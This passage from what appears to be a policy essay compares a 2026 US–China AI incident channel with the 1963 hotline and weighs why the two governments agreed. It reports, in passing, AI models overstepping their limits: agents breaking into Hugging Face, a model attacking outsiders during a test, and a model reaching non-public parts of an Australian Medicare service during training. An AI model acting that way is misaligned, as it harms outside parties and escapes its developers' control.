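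There is also good reason to think the talks would have happened anyway. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a Chinese government researcher, called for official AI talks to resume. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos. Trump had said in October 2025 that he would visit China the following spring, so the summit didn't depend on the alarm over Mythos either.

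Once the presidents had planned several meetings in a year, their officials needed results to announce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the AI channel was part of a package with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, thought progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. He is probably right about AI in general, but an incident channel is one of the few AI measures that would also be easy to agree on.

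Unofficial US–China talks had kept such ideas under discussion. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who hosts Tsinghua CISS discussions on these talks, proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She also called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and wanted the two countries to work on narrow issues where they clearly shared a risk.

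The incident channel would do little to stop criminals from getting hold of a model like Mythos, which is what officials feared during the April alarm. It is better suited to events like those of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a British test. Those events may have done more than the April alarm to shape the September agreement, but the governments didn't give either as the reason in their published statements.

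Biden announced something about AI at each of his last two meetings with Xi, in 2023 and 2024, without an alarm like the one over Mythos. Trump and Xi would therefore probably have announced something in 2026 even without it. The alarm may have made American officials more willing to make a deal, and it may have affected which measure they chose, but there isn't enough evidence to say it caused the agreement.

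### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

The channel has less in common with the Cold War "red telephone" than that nickname suggests. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the two.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Urgent messages between the two leaders | Alerts about serious AI incidents |
| Legal form | A signed memorandum | Similar sentences in two separate summaries |
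| Technical detail | An annex on routes, equipment and costs | None published |
| Staffing | Each government keeps its end working and takes messages promptly to its leader | Not public |
| When to use it | In an emergency, which the memorandum doesn't define | After a serious incident, also undefined |
| From alarm to agreement | 235 days | About 170 days |
| From agreement to opening | 10 weeks | No opening announced |

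These periods run from Khrushchev's radio message of 28 October 1962 and from Anthropic's announcement in early April 2026. The United States and China agreed two months faster than the United States and the Soviet Union had, but on much less. Neither government seems to have announced by 4 December, ten weeks after the Washington summit, that the channel was working.

The 1963 US–Soviet hotline didn't require the two governments to define an emergency, because each leader could decide when to write to the other. With an AI alert system, somebody below the president has to decide which few of the many failures, break-ins and strange results the other country should hear about.

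The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents is a closer precedent, because it lists what each side must report. Among other things, each must tell the other about unexplained incidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation, unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and planned missile launches that would go beyond its own borders in the other's direction.

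EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the US and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

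An incident in Australia shows how hard it would be to decide when to report an AI break-in to another government. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics while OpenAI was training and evaluating the model. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, OpenAI would first have had to tell Washington. Washington would then have had to choose between reporting the break-in at once, when it might look like American spying, and waiting for an investigation, at the risk that Chinese technicians would discover the break-in themselves.

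Even a clear list of incidents wouldn't ensure that anyone answered, and Ruhl's worry about China ignoring hotlines in a crisis applies here too. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings between officials as a partial remedy, like those the two militaries hold under their agreement on safety at sea. They think such talks last when the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. Regular meetings would also give the two governments a chance to agree on the list before they needed it.

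After ten weeks, it is too soon to call the channel a failure. Its details may exist in private, and it can work without their being published. But outsiders in 2026 have to rely on officials' accounts of what was promised, whereas in 1963 anyone could read what the US and Soviet governments had promised to build.

### The competition went on

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took further steps to keep advanced AI chips from China. These covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, Bloomberg reported. Bessent said the following day that American developers had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

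Bessent argued that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, but this is also where the 2026 talks most resemble the 1963 agreements, which didn't slow the arms race.

It is more surprising that China accepted the incident channel without getting any relief from chip controls, which its delegation had wanted in Geneva. Singer suggests that Beijing takes the danger more seriously than it did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that its results were similar to his company's. Or the channel may have required so little of China that there was nothing to bargain over. Both explanations could be true, but the second would be enough to explain why China accepted.

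### Fear, interests and ready measures in 2026

This episode gives the fear explanation little support. Neither president showed fear in Cohen's strict sense, and Trump made his "hoax" remark only eleven days before the White House announced the incident channel. A small agreement between leaders who showed no such fear is consistent with Cohen's theory, but it can't show that shared fear produces agreements.

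State interests easily explain what the agreement contains. Neither country gains if one mistakes an accident for an attack, and neither had to open a data centre to inspectors or hold back a model. Xi got a visible sign of stable relations and Trump kept his chip controls. State interests explain the timing less well, because most of this was equally true in May 2024, when Ruhl was already calling for an AI hotline and the Geneva meeting produced nothing.

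The third explanation fits the timing better. By September 2026 the proposal for an incident line was at least two years old, the trade truce and the series of summits had made politics favourable in both countries, and the Mythos alarm and the summer's break-ins had drawn attention to the problem. This closely matches Kingdon's policy window. Politics may have mattered most, because Biden and Xi also announced an AI agreement at their November 2024 summit. Their agreement only stated a principle about nuclear weapons, whereas Trump and Xi agreed to build a channel for AI incidents. That difference may be the best evidence that the shocks of 2026 had some effect.

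The talks didn't test the harder conditions, because the two governments could agree on a communication channel without being able to make OpenAI or DeepSeek stop training a model, or to check whether the other side had done so.
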